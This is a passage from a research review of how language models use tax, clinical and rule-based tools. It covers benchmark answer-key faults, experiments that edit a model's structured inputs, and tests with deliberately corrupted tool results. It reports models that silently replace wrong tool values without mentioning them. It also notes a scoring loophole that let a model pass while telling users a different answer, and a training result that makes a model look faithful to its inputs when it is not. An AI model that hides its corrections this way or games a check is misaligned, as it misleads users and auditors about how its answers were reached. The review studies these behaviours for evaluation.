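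They counted an answer as correct if it matched to the nearest dollar, and priced the rest as follows:

- No answer costs $270, the Internal Revenue Service's figure for what an average American spends on filing.
- An overpayment costs the amount overpaid.
- An underpayment costs 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed, and otherwise nothing.

The cells below give correct answers, wrong answers and refusals out of 100, then the average cost per case.

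| Who writes what | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax | 48 / 52 / 0, $533 | 56 / 44 / 0, $6,432 | 76 / 24 / 0, $299 |
| Model writes rules and facts | 39 / 31 / 30, $229 | 75 / 15 / 10, $47 | 53 / 13 / 34, $123 |
| People write rules, model writes facts | 87 / 8 / 5, $248 | 81 / 13 / 6, $60 | 86 / 9 / 5, $16 |

GPT-5 got 53 cases right when it had to write the whole program, instead of 76. But its wrong answers also fell from 24 to 13, and the average cost fell by more than half. For o3, writing the program improved every measure. When o3 did the calculations itself, it was wrong 44 times, at an average of about $14,600 per error, so some of the errors must have been very large.

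The human-written rules raised the number of correct answers for all three models. SARA's answer key came from the same rules, so the tool could hardly be wrong, and the remaining errors arose when the model translated the facts. The prompt included five similar cases, already translated, as examples. With five randomly chosen cases instead, GPT-4.1's correct answers fell from 87 to 71. Every approach failed on two cases in which an employer hires overlapping groups of workers at different times of the year.

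A system can also refuse to answer whenever two methods disagree. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same figure by its own calculation and by the human-written rules, it gave 47 correct answers, no wrong ones and 53 refusals. The cost was $143.10 per case, all of it for professionals. When it had to reach the same figure twice using the human-written rules, it gave 81 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, at a cost of $40 per case. A firm that can't tolerate errors would prefer the first version despite its higher cost. Still, 47 correct answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

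The dollar figures are rough. One huge error can dominate an average over 100 cases, and GPT-4.1's $248 has a 90% interval of plus or minus $342. Small underpayments cost nothing, so a system that understated every bill by $4,000 would appear to have no cost. The paper's discussion gives the best cost as $49.48, but its results go as low as $15.78.

### Who wrote the answer key

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on completing 51 fairly simple American tax returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line exactly right on 32% of returns and within $5 on 52%. It got 81% of individual lines right, but an early mistake in a return carries through to the lines that depend on it.

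Some errors came more from misapplying the rules than from arithmetic. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the 10% and 12% tax rates and got a tax of $2,789. The tax authority requires people with incomes under $100,000 to look up their tax in a table, which gives $2,792.

The researchers work for Column Tax, a company that makes tax-calculation software, and they took the cases from the tests for that software. Its baseline score of 100% was therefore guaranteed. They conclude that people still need such software, which may well be right, but they never gave a model access to it. The benchmark shows that the models of mid-2025 were bad at doing tax returns unaided, but not how well a model would do with Column Tax's software.

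*PolicyBench* comes from PolicyEngine, an organisation whose software computes household taxes and benefits. *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) compares models with and without the tool on the February 2026 version of the benchmark. The models had to compute 14 quantities, such as income tax and food assistance, for each of 100 invented American households. Working from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 10% of the reference answer 62% to 71% of the time. With the tool, all three scored 100%, and no answer was off by as much as a dollar.

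The reference answers come from the same software as the tool. The scoring program at first read each model's written reply and sometimes extracted the household's income instead of the answer, so MaxGhenis changed it to read the tool's result directly. An earlier change had supplied the household's details to the tool whenever the model left them out. A model could therefore score 100% even if it called the tool without describing the household and then told the user a different answer. The current version of the benchmark tests models only without tools, and PolicyEngine describes its answers as reference outputs, "not administrative truth".

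Aethis, which makes software for deciding eligibility under a set of rules, published a similar comparison in July 2026. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) focuses on exceptions to exceptions. In one of its examples, an insurance policy for building projects doesn't cover sound work that builders damage to reach a defect. Projects worth £100 million or more get this cover back, unless the defect was in the design. Projects worth £500 million or more get it back even for design defects. So damage done to reach a design defect is insured on a £500 million project but not on a £200 million one.

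The company's engine answered all 225 cases correctly, which Simpson and colleagues say follows from running the rules that define the right answers. They guarantee that the engine executes a rule correctly, but not that the rule correctly translates the law. The main author, who is not a lawyer, supplied the expected answers for the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist had independently checked them.

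The vendor also tested the engine on 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks with answers the vendor didn't write. The engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models, and on some tasks it beat Anthropic's models by as much as 41 percentage points. GPT-5.4's largest deficits were mostly due to the format of the prompt. The LegalBench result is better evidence for the engine than its perfect score, although it still comes from the vendor.

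A fixed program tends to score below 100% when the answer key is independent of it. Lu and colleagues' program scored 79.9% against doctors' plans because doctors sometimes depart from a guideline or read it differently. That figure is more useful to a hospital than a score of 100% against an answer key that the program generated.

Independent answer keys can also be wrong. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that test the application of written rules and found faults that change scores. In one tax benchmark, the instructions say to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the answers did not replace negative results with zero. For one taxpayer, it used −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387 instead of a bill of $703. Correcting the fault changed 27 of the 300 answers. Before the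 correction, a tool running the faulty program would have scored 100%, while a model that followed the instructions lost marks.

### Rules that a model writes in advance

A language model can also contribute before there are any cases, by helping to write the tool. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, used GPT-5 to write clinical checklists in which every item counts for one point. Their method has four steps:

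1. The model proposes yes-or-no rules about routine measurements. It sees summary statistics but no individual patient's record.
2. Fixed code tests each rule on patient data, and discards rules that predict too little or overlap too much with earlier ones.
3. A second model removes rules that make no clinical sense.
4. A third model assembles a short checklist, which the code tests before it sets the threshold.

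One of the resulting checklists identifies people with cystic fibrosis at high risk of dying. It has four items: a drop in lung function of at least 15% from the best value in five years, lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value, lung function at or below 30%, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A reader can see from the checklist that a patient whose lung function is 25% of the predicted value is always rated high risk, because that value meets both the 50% and 30% thresholds.

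On eight prediction tasks with hospital data, the checklists had an average c-statistic of 0.71. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input its own weight, reached 0.72, so the checklists were only slightly less accurate. When the researchers let the model write checklists without the tests on data, the average fell to 0.59. The model was a useful source of ideas, but the researchers needed the data to tell which ones were good.

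Rules copied from a guideline or a paper need a different check, a comparison with the original text. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft the code for their guidelines, then tested and reviewed it themselves and froze it before the evaluation. If about 12% of Jin and colleagues' 2,164 calculators have faulty logic, as in the sample, around 270 of them will repeat their mistakes for every patient, but a reviewer has to find each mistake only once.

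The main practical problem with the human-written tax rules in Jurayj and colleagues' study is the labour of translating the law into code. Groups in France and Canada have begun to do this by hand for tax law or policy proposals. Models might solve this problem if they can write a good first draft, since specialists would then mainly have to check it.

### What remains of the advantage in 2026

The medical comparisons above used models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, or small open models. They are useful as history and for what they show about extraction, but they don't show how much a calculator adds to a leading model at the end of 2026. Newer evidence on tax and written rules shows that the gap between results with and without the tool has narrowed considerably.

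Xiao and Cai gave 96 SARA tax cases to three of the smaller 2026 models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, without any tools. The official scoring program accepted only 8 or 9 answers from each because it deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into nearly $26 million. After they repaired it, the models had 91, 87 and 88 correct answers. This scoring allows an error of about 10%, so the results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 76 exact answers in 2025. Still, small models without tools now get at least nine in ten of these cases roughly right. On the 300 longer tax problems with the corrected key, GPT-6 Luna got 261 right and the other two got 224 and 220, so a tool has more room to improve the results there.

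The gap between models with and without the tool narrowed during Simpson and colleagues' study. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on an invented law about spacecraft crews. They reran each of the seven failed cases ten times, and the model got every rerun wrong. A prompt telling it to consider every exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. When they repeated the main test in April with the same prompt and model name, Opus 4.6 got 67 cases right. GPT-5.4 first got 56 of 58 insurance cases right, then 74 of 74 on an enlarged set. On 20 harder cases, the engine and GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting got every case right, and three other model configurations each missed the same case.

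The company now bases its argument more on stability than on accuracy. A model's score can rise or fall without notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft cases. OpenAI had withdrawn another of the models by April, so nobody could repeat its test. The two-case drop could be chance, and the company has an interest in the argument because it sells fixed rules. The argument is still fair for organisations that rent their models from a supplier, but an organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can keep it unchanged, as it could a tool.

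A tool supplies knowledge of the current rules, among other things, but a model may be able to get that knowledge by reading. In *PolicyBench*, the models had to remember the tax and benefit rules of 12 states, which helps explain why even Claude Sonnet 4.6, released after the first tests, reached only 72%. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested nine recent models on filing complete tax returns. Access to the tax authority's documents raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the group's main measure by 7.3 percentage points. The stronger models make most of their remaining errors in a few areas. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, is about five times as likely to make an error on the deduction for medical and dental costs as it is on average.

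Models that can write and run code need a calculator less for arithmetic. A model can write a ten-line program for CHA2DS2-VASc, run it and get 5. But the model then also supplies the points and the threshold, and it may include sex for one patient and omit it for the next. Jurayj and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of this among the studies here. Letting models write the rules as well as the facts raised o3's count of correct answers and lowered GPT-5's. Human-written rules raised the count for all three OpenAI models, but DeepSeek-R1 got only 40 cases right with them, compared with 74 when it calculated the tax itself. The models were from 2025 and had to write in Prolog, an unusual language, so today's models would probably do better. Settling the question would require comparing a current leading model that writes its own code with the same model calling a validated tool, on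 cases where neither the model nor the tool produced the answer key.

For well-known rules and clean inputs, a specialized tool is probably only slightly more accurate than the best models now. Its advantage should be larger over small models, on long forms where every line must be exact, and for rules that can't be in a model's training data, such as a bank's private scorecard.

A faulty tool can make a capable model less accurate. Xiao and Cai gave the same three small models 69 bankruptcy problems about how much property a couple can protect from creditors. Without help, every model solved all 69. When given intermediate amounts from the benchmark, some of which were too low, the models solved 50, 66 and 65.

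### Accuracy and auditability

A benchmark scores final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer through an incorrect calculation. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's judgments are easier to audit.

Xiao and Cai found an example in a Prolog program that accompanies one of the SARA cases. Alice supports her father, Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for her and $2,000 for each dependent, so the correct total is $4,000. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, but it passed because its total was also $4,000. Such a program could easily give the wrong total if Alice had two dependents or none. The fault didn't show in the program's score, but the auditors could find it because the program is readable.

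Something similar must have happened in Jin and colleagues' multiple-choice test. With GPT-4, the system answered 307 of 350 questions correctly, but its first choice of calculator was right in only 288, so in at least 19 questions it reached the right answer after first choosing the wrong calculator. It may have switched to the right one, used another calculator that happened to give the same answer, or guessed correctly from the options. These all score the same on a benchmark, but they are very different for a doctor who has to defend the decision.

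A tool can also improve the audit record while lowering accuracy. GPT-5 solved fewer tax cases when it wrote a program than when it calculated directly, but each answer came with a program that someone could rerun. Jurayj and colleagues value this because the program is guaranteed to have produced the answer, whereas a model's written reasoning may not have. However, when the model also writes the rules, a reviewer has to check a new set of rules for every taxpayer. If people write the rules, the reviewer only has to check the facts. The researchers leave the question of how people would fare with the system to later studies.

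Some benchmarks now give credit for evidence as well as answers. Vals AI's *tax agent bench* multiplies the score for each answer by 0.7 + 0.3*q*, where *q* is the share of its citations that lead to a real and authoritative document. A perfect answer whose citations all fail gets 70%, the same as an answer that earned 70% before the multiplier and has flawless citations, though a reviewer could check the sources of only the second. A citation counts as good if the document exists and is authoritative, which is easier to establish than whether the document supports the answer.

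DAPLab's *TaxBench* shows more about the process because it compares each field of a return with a reviewed reference and separates errors in selecting a rule, obtaining missing information and calculating. Some of the taxpayer's information is withheld, so the model has to ask for it. A developer who sees that most errors come from missing information knows that a better tax engine won't fix them. But the benchmark measures a system's average performance on cases where the right answer is already known. An auditor looking at one real return has only the audit record, and the benchmark score doesn't show whether that record contains enough to find a mistake.

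## Experiments that edit the structured inputs to a decision

A correct answer doesn't show that the inputs in the audit record produced it. Suppose a model reads the notes of the 60-year-old woman whose only risk factor is high blood pressure, lists her seven values and recommends an anticoagulant. It may have based the advice on the list, or it may have based it on the notes and written the list alongside. Someone could test this by changing "high blood pressure: yes" to "no" in the list and leaving her notes alone. Her score would fall from 2 to 1, so the advice should change if the model based it on the list.

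If the decision always changes as the rule requires, the list *determines* the decision. If the decision also depends on other things, such as the notes or an answer memorized in training, the list only *informs* it. A doctor who corrects a wrong entry will also correct the advice if the list determines the decision, but may get the same wrong advice again if the list only informs it.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, measured how often models follow such edits. They used four tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision:

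| Dataset | What the model writes first | The rule | A typical edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | A checklist of 6 to 8 items, each true or false | Count the items marked true | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking claims) | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions | Combine the answers into "supported" or "refuted" | Flip an answer |
| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | A database-style query | Run the query | Swap a column or an operator |
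| CRUXEval (predicting what a short program returns) | The value of each variable, line by line | Finish the calculation from those values | Change a value |

The model first writes the structure and its decision. The researchers then edit the structure but not the original case, and put the edited structure into the model's reply as if the model had written it. The model then writes only the final decision. Because the rule is fixed, each edit implies exactly one correct new decision.

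They tested 12 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. For Qwen 3, they switched off the mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

### Two chemistry students

In one of the researchers' examples, a student explains why removing each additional electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item, on how potential energy relates to ionization energy, from true to false. The model then gave a 6, again matching the number of true items.

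For another student, the model marked two checklist items wrongly and gave a grade of 6. The researchers replaced its checklist with the correct one, which had two true items, and the model changed its grade to 2. They present this as a successful correction and say the original checklist supported a 6, but that checklist had only four true items, so the first grade already did not match it.

*Initial agreement*, which the researchers call in-distribution faithfulness, is the share of cases in which the model's first decision matches the one its own structure implies. *Lasting agreement*, which they call strong faithfulness, is the share in which the decision matches both before and after the edit. In the earlier notation, with *m* now standing for the structure and a star marking the versions after the edit, initial agreement requires *d* = *C*(*m*), and lasting agreement also requires *d*\*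 = *C*(*m*\*). The first student counts towards both measures. Judged by a count of the true items, the second counts towards neither, even though the model followed the correction.

The *gap* is initial agreement minus lasting agreement. If a model agrees with its checklist in 80 of 100 cases and also follows the edit in 55 of those, the gap is 25 percentage points.

### How often models followed the edits

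The average gap was roughly 20 points on three of the four tasks and about 10 or less on tables. The results below show initial agreement, then lasting agreement, for five of the models.

| Model | Chemistry | Fact-checking | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 92%, 68% | 84%, 65% | 48%, 16% |
| Falcon-3 7B | 76%, 55% | 87%, 76% | 46%, 29% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63%, 52% | 72%, 31% | 55%, 30% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70%, 64% | 81%, 59% | 60%, 43% |
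| Qwen-3 235B | 83%, 70% | 45%, 10% | 74%, 15% |

Initial agreement on tables averaged only 24% across eight models, so it had little room to fall after the edit. The smaller gap on tables therefore doesn't mean that models followed their queries more closely. About 58% of the cases that agreed at first also agreed after the edit, close to the 61% for chemistry.

The fact-checking figures are less certain than the others. Somov and colleagues give two sets of results for the same eight models, with an average gap of 48 points in one and 20 in the other.

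A gap can also arise when a model follows its checklist every time but sometimes miscounts. Suppose it counts correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. Initial agreement is then 80%, lasting agreement is 0.8² or 64%, and the gap is 16 points. The same calculation for each of the 12 models on chemistry predicts an average gap of 19 points, and the actual average was 18. Miscounting could therefore account for most of the chemistry result, though not for every model. Qwen-3 4B had a gap of 24 points, while the calculation predicts 7.

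Miscounting can't explain the largest model's result on code. Its initial agreement of 74% would produce a gap of about 19 points, but the actual gap was 59. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. The researchers changed the 4 to a 7, which implies an answer of 14. A model that can run the function without the intermediate values may go back to the code and answer 8. Larger Qwen models did badly on this task, and Somov and colleagues conclude that capable models were bypassing the edited values.

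The function returns 8. The experiment measures whether the structure determines the decision, not whether the decision is right, so a model that notices a planted error and disregards it scores as unfaithful. An auditor still has a problem if the record contains a 7 but the decision was based on a 4.

Even when a decision follows an edit to its structured input, that doesn't prove the original structure determined the original decision. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two ways of changing a step in Qwen3-4B's reasoning on invented lookup puzzles. Editing the text changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Keeping the text and replacing the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing that step) changed the answer in 76.9%. Part of the difference may come from the replacement method, since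 replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the question changed only 83% of answers. But text edits probably overstate how much a model relies on what it wrote.

The chemistry test does avoid one known weakness of such experiments. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that models can seem sensitive to edited reasoning because the text contains an answer for them to copy. A chemistry checklist contains no total, so the model has to work one out.

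### Planting errors and correcting them

Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The difference was clearest in chemistry and smallest in fact-checking. This is a problem for a hospital, where a reviewer edits a list of inputs to correct a mistake.

However, the researchers planted errors where the model's structure had been right and made corrections where it had been wrong, so the corrections probably fell on harder cases. Pan and Pan (2026) measured the effect of this kind of sorting in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, which edited GLM-5.3's reasoning on 1,000 arithmetic problems. The model responded appropriately 7.4 percentage points more often on the problems it had first answered correctly than on the full set. The difference between correctly and incorrectly answered problems must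 be larger, because the full set includes the correct ones. Models may therefore resist corrections partly because those cases are harder, and a fair comparison would need to make both kinds of edit on equally difficult cases.

Another possible cause is that models stick to an early conclusion. Somov and colleagues suggest this for fact-checking, where training may already incline a model towards a verdict on the claim. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a clinical task, where a model often returned to its first diagnosis after edits to its reasoning.

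### Giving the last step to a tool

The researchers then repeated the test on eight models with a tool for the last step. In the chemistry version, the model fills in the checklist and passes a list of true and false values to a program that counts the true ones. The researchers treat this count as the decision, so after an edit the model only has to pass on the edited values instead of its original ones.

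The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. On fact-checking it was 3 points or less for every model, down from as much as 63. The main exceptions were small models on chemistry, where Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B had a gap of 18. These models had trouble writing a correct tool call. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had gaps of at most 2 points.

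Somov and colleagues infer that most of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. That is likely for chemistry, given the effect of miscounting. It is less clear elsewhere, because the tool does the calculation for the model and also prevents it from using the original case when it decides, and either change would shrink the gap. The fact-checking result is even harder to interpret because the instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't say how to combine the answers, so the model has to infer from a few examples a rule that the tool already contains.

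The result is encouraging for this arrangement because even a fairly small model that has written down "high blood pressure: no" will usually pass "no" to the tool. The experiment didn't test whether "no" was the right value to extract. It also ended when the tool returned its answer, so it didn't test what the model does with that answer. In ordinary use, a model could receive the 6 and still tell the student they had earned a 7. Researchers have to test that step separately, by giving models tool results and reading what they write.

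Nor did the tool make the decisions more accurate. Without any edits, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Answer without a structure | Structure, then the model decides | Structure, then the tool decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 82% | 59% | 50% |
| Tables | 41% | 49% | 28% |
| Code | Not reported | 40% | 30% |

The averages without a structure leave out the largest model. On fact-checking, models did best when they gave a verdict directly. A tool carries every mistake in the checklist through to the decision, but a model that makes the decision itself can sometimes reach the right verdict despite a bad checklist. An auditor can find and correct the mistakes more easily when the tool decides, but the decisions don't improve until someone does that. Most of the models were also small, and a stronger one would presumably fill in the checklist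 better.

### Stronger instructions and further training

If a system leaves the last step to the model, its developers might tell the model to obey the checklist. Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. One warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to prefer the structure to the original case. The other told the model to treat the structure as the highest authority, even when it conflicted with common sense.

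The prompts brought little consistent benefit. On chemistry, the strongest one raised Qwen-3 8B's lasting agreement from 52% to 63% but lowered Llama-3.1 8B's from 27% to 17%. On fact-checking, it lowered Qwen-3 8B's from 31% to 21% and raised Llama-3.1 8B's from 26% to 35%.

The results for larger models are more encouraging. On fact-checking, the same prompt raised lasting agreement from 46% to 65% for Qwen-3 14B, from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B, and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B. For Qwen-3 235B, agreement fell from 10% to 1%, but accuracy also fell to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would get about half right, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the model's replies. On code, that model stayed at about 15% regardless of the prompt.

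The researchers also trained two models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. The preferred answer followed the edited structure, and the other kept the original decision. Qwen-3 8B's lasting agreement rose from 52% to 73% on chemistry, from 19% to 26% on tables and from 30% to 37% on code. Llama-3.1 8B improved by only 1 to 3 points on three tasks and by 12 points on code, where its results varied widely between training runs.

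On fact-checking, training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its initial agreement from 72% to 93%, but its lasting agreement fell from 31% to 29%. The trained model would look much more trustworthy to someone who never edited its checklists. A hospital that only checks whether advice matches the recorded inputs could mistake such a model for one whose inputs determine its advice.

An overlapping team later rewarded models for agreeing with their own written calculations. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write a *computational graph*, a list of numbers and operations that ordinary software can execute, followed by an answer. On competition mathematics, lasting agreement was 40.2% after this training, compared with 21.4% for models that had only learnt from example graphs. The gains on two other sets of problems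 were 3 to 4 percentage points.

The training failed completely on school arithmetic problems in which the researchers had redefined the four operations. The prompt gave the new definitions, such as "+" meaning "add the numbers and subtract 2". When software executed Qwen3-4B's graphs, the answer was right 44.29% of the time, but the answers the model wrote itself were right only 0.20% of the time. Of those written answers, 42.0% were correct for the ordinary version of the problem. The model had often set up the new calculation properly and then written an answer apparently memorized in training. None of the four models had any lasting agreement on these problems.

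A model could make the same mistake with a clinical score that has two versions. If told to use CHA2DS2-VA, it might list a woman's values correctly but then give the total from the older, more familiar CHA2DS2-VASc.

### What stronger models might do

Nobody appears to have repeated the protocol on the leading commercial models. Somov and colleagues say the test requires more control over inputs and reasoning than most closed models allow.

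The closest evidence comes from *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), which gave 13 models partly finished solutions to school mathematics problems that contained planted arithmetic errors. It scored answers against the original problem, so a model did well if it did *not* follow the edit. With 100 problems for each type of error, accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one percentage point higher with the errors. The problems had no fixed checklist or tool, but the results suggest that small models tend to build on a wrong intermediate value and large ones tend to correct it.

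Large models might therefore do badly on lasting agreement because they are better at spotting errors. But they don't reliably notice every change. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models detect edits to their own reasoning with very modest accuracy.

It also matters whether the model reports a repair. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, the partial solution gives 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that this was a typo and continued with 33. Mistral Large also used 33 but did not mention the error. A reviewer could check Gemini's correction at once, but Mistral's response left two conflicting numbers unexplained. Somov and colleagues' format allows only a final decision, so both models would appear to ignore the edit. A test for systems built on today's leading models should let the model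 object, and should separately count models that follow an edit, reject it openly, or depart from it without saying so.

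## Experiments with wrong or missing tool results

Somov and colleagues didn't test what a model does with the answer a tool returns. This is hard to see when the tool works properly. If the program returns 5 for the 76-year-old woman and the model writes 5, the model may have copied the number, or added up the points itself and got the same total.

Researchers can test whether a model adopts a tool's result or overrides it by secretly changing the result. Suppose the program computes 5 but the experimenter gives the model 1 instead. If the model writes 1, it has adopted the wrong result. If it writes 5, it has overridden the tool, and the experimenter can check whether it mentioned the 1 or called the program again.

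A fair test also includes correct tool results. Some researchers also ask the model the same question without the tool to identify which wrong results replaced an answer it could have got right alone.

### A calculator that is sometimes wrong

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models a calculator and 500 school arithmetic word problems. The prompt told the models to use the calculator and didn't mention that it might be wrong. Each call had a 15% chance of returning a plausible error. Wrong whole numbers were off by 1 or 2 or had two neighbouring digits swapped, and any other wrong number was off by 5%. Each model did the problems twice, with a different set of errors each time.

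In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 asked the calculator for 2 × 3 and got 5. It used 6 instead, without repeating the call or mentioning the 5, and reached the right answer. The researchers call this kind of silent override a quiet replacement. To count such cases, they used a program to search the rest of each run for the wrong and true values. They classed a replacement as quiet if the model neither repeated the call nor soon afterwards wrote any of 19 phrases suggesting it had noticed a problem.

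The percentages below are shares of the errors whose outcome the program could determine. The last column shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the first call in a run returned an error.

| Model | Used the wrong value | Replaced it after a new call or with a remark | Replaced it quietly | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 34% | 57% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 53% | 36% | 7 |
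| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 55% | 42% | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 70% | 22% | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 77% | 18% | 9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 13 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2% | 88% | 10% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 0% | 37% | 54 |

Seven of the eight models rejected about 90% or more of the wrong values. Llama 3.1 70B, the oldest model, never repeated a calculation and used most of the wrong values it received. The other models differed mainly in how openly they corrected the values. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced 260 of 460 wrong values without saying so, and Mistral Large 3 did the same with 201 of 237.

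Nemotron's share of quiet replacements is misleadingly low because it often got stuck in loops, and the program counted the repeated calls as checks. Mistral's figures exclude the third or so of its runs that ended in server errors. Two people judged a sample of errors, and one confirmed 75% of the replacements that the program had labelled quiet, while the other confirmed 87%. The program also missed many that they would have included. Some models don't return their reasoning, so they may have noted an error where the researchers couldn't see it.

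The accuracy figures are based on the first call because a model that struggles makes more calls and so meets more errors, which makes the errors look more harmful than they are. For Nemotron, the gap between runs with and without errors was about 26 points, but it was 8 points when runs were compared only by whether the first call was wrong.

Most of these silent overrides were improvements, and scoring only the final answers would not reveal a problem. But the record of Claude's run shows a 5 from the calculator and a 6 in Claude's working, with no explanation. If a hospital's program returned 1 and the model's advice assumed 5, a reviewer would have to work out whether the program or the model was wrong. The hospital might also never learn that its program has a bug, which would keep affecting patients whenever the model didn't notice the error.

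### Numbers that a model can't work out for itself

Adeniji and colleagues then gave five of the models 280 chemistry questions about the energies and other properties of molecules, such as how much energy a reaction releases. The models had a search tool that turned a molecule's name into a standard notation, a lookup tool that returned stored values, and the same calculator. Each tool again had a 15% chance of returning an error. When the lookup tool was wrong, it either returned the value for another molecule, temperature or method, or changed the right value by 0.5% to 3%.

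| Model | Wrong calculations used, arithmetic | Wrong calculations used, chemistry | Wrong lookups used, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 100% | 155 of 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 72% | 156 of 159 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 75% | 143 of 147 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 23% | 159 of 172 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 22% | 68 of 68 |
| All five | 11% | 63% | 681 of 702 |

The models used 97% of the wrong lookup results and repeated only 2 of the 718 lookups. When the first lookup in a run was wrong, every model's accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. The researchers call the lack of checking a structural limit rather than a lapse, because a model has nothing to compare a stored energy with.

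The calculator's errors fall in between. Three models had repeated 41% to 70% of the faulty calculations in arithmetic, but no model repeated any in chemistry. The energies have several decimal places, which makes them harder to subtract than small whole numbers. The errors also differed in size, with most arithmetic results off by 1 or 2 and the chemistry results off by 5%. Adeniji and colleagues therefore claim only the direction of the effect. Mistral and gpt-oss-20b still rejected more than three-quarters of the wrong calculations, so some models could evidently do the subtraction.

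Wrong search results did little damage, as four models used only 10% to 21% of them. This was because the models often skipped the search result and gave the molecule's name straight to the lookup tool, not because they detected the errors.

So these models tended to correct results they could recompute, often without mentioning it, and to accept those they couldn't. If the program returned a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1 for the woman of 76, a good model would probably notice, because the score is a sum of a few small whole numbers from a table that the models have learnt. But if a bug made QRisk3 return 8.9% instead of 13.3% for a man of 56, both numbers would look reasonable, and no model could work out the formula without running code. The same is true of a bank's private scorecard. A model's own arithmetic therefore protects people mainly when the score is so simple that they hardly needed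 a tool, and an organisation that uses a more complicated score has to test the tool to find its errors.

### Models that could have answered alone

A model may accept a wrong answer from a tool even when it can work out the right one itself. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools. The first searched the web for answers to factual questions. The second was another language model that read documents and returned five-sentence summaries. The third ran code that the tested model wrote for calculations such as logarithms, powers and long divisions.

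The researchers replaced the relevant part of each result with a plausible error. In a search for the chancellor of Germany, for instance, they replaced the correct name with Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. They also asked the model each question three times without a tool, and treated it as able to answer alone if at least two answers were right.

| Tool | Wrong results adopted | Wrong results adopted where the model could answer alone |
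|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Yang and colleagues call the figures in the last column the "override rate", because the tool's result overrides the model's own answer. A high rate therefore means that the model defers too much to the tool.

It often makes sense for a model to defer to a search engine, because facts change after its training ends, and models adopted more errors on fast-changing topics. Deferring is harder to justify for facts that can't change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a corrupted search. Stronger models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted about half of the wrong search results on a smaller set of questions, and 33% to 40% on questions they could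 answer on their own.

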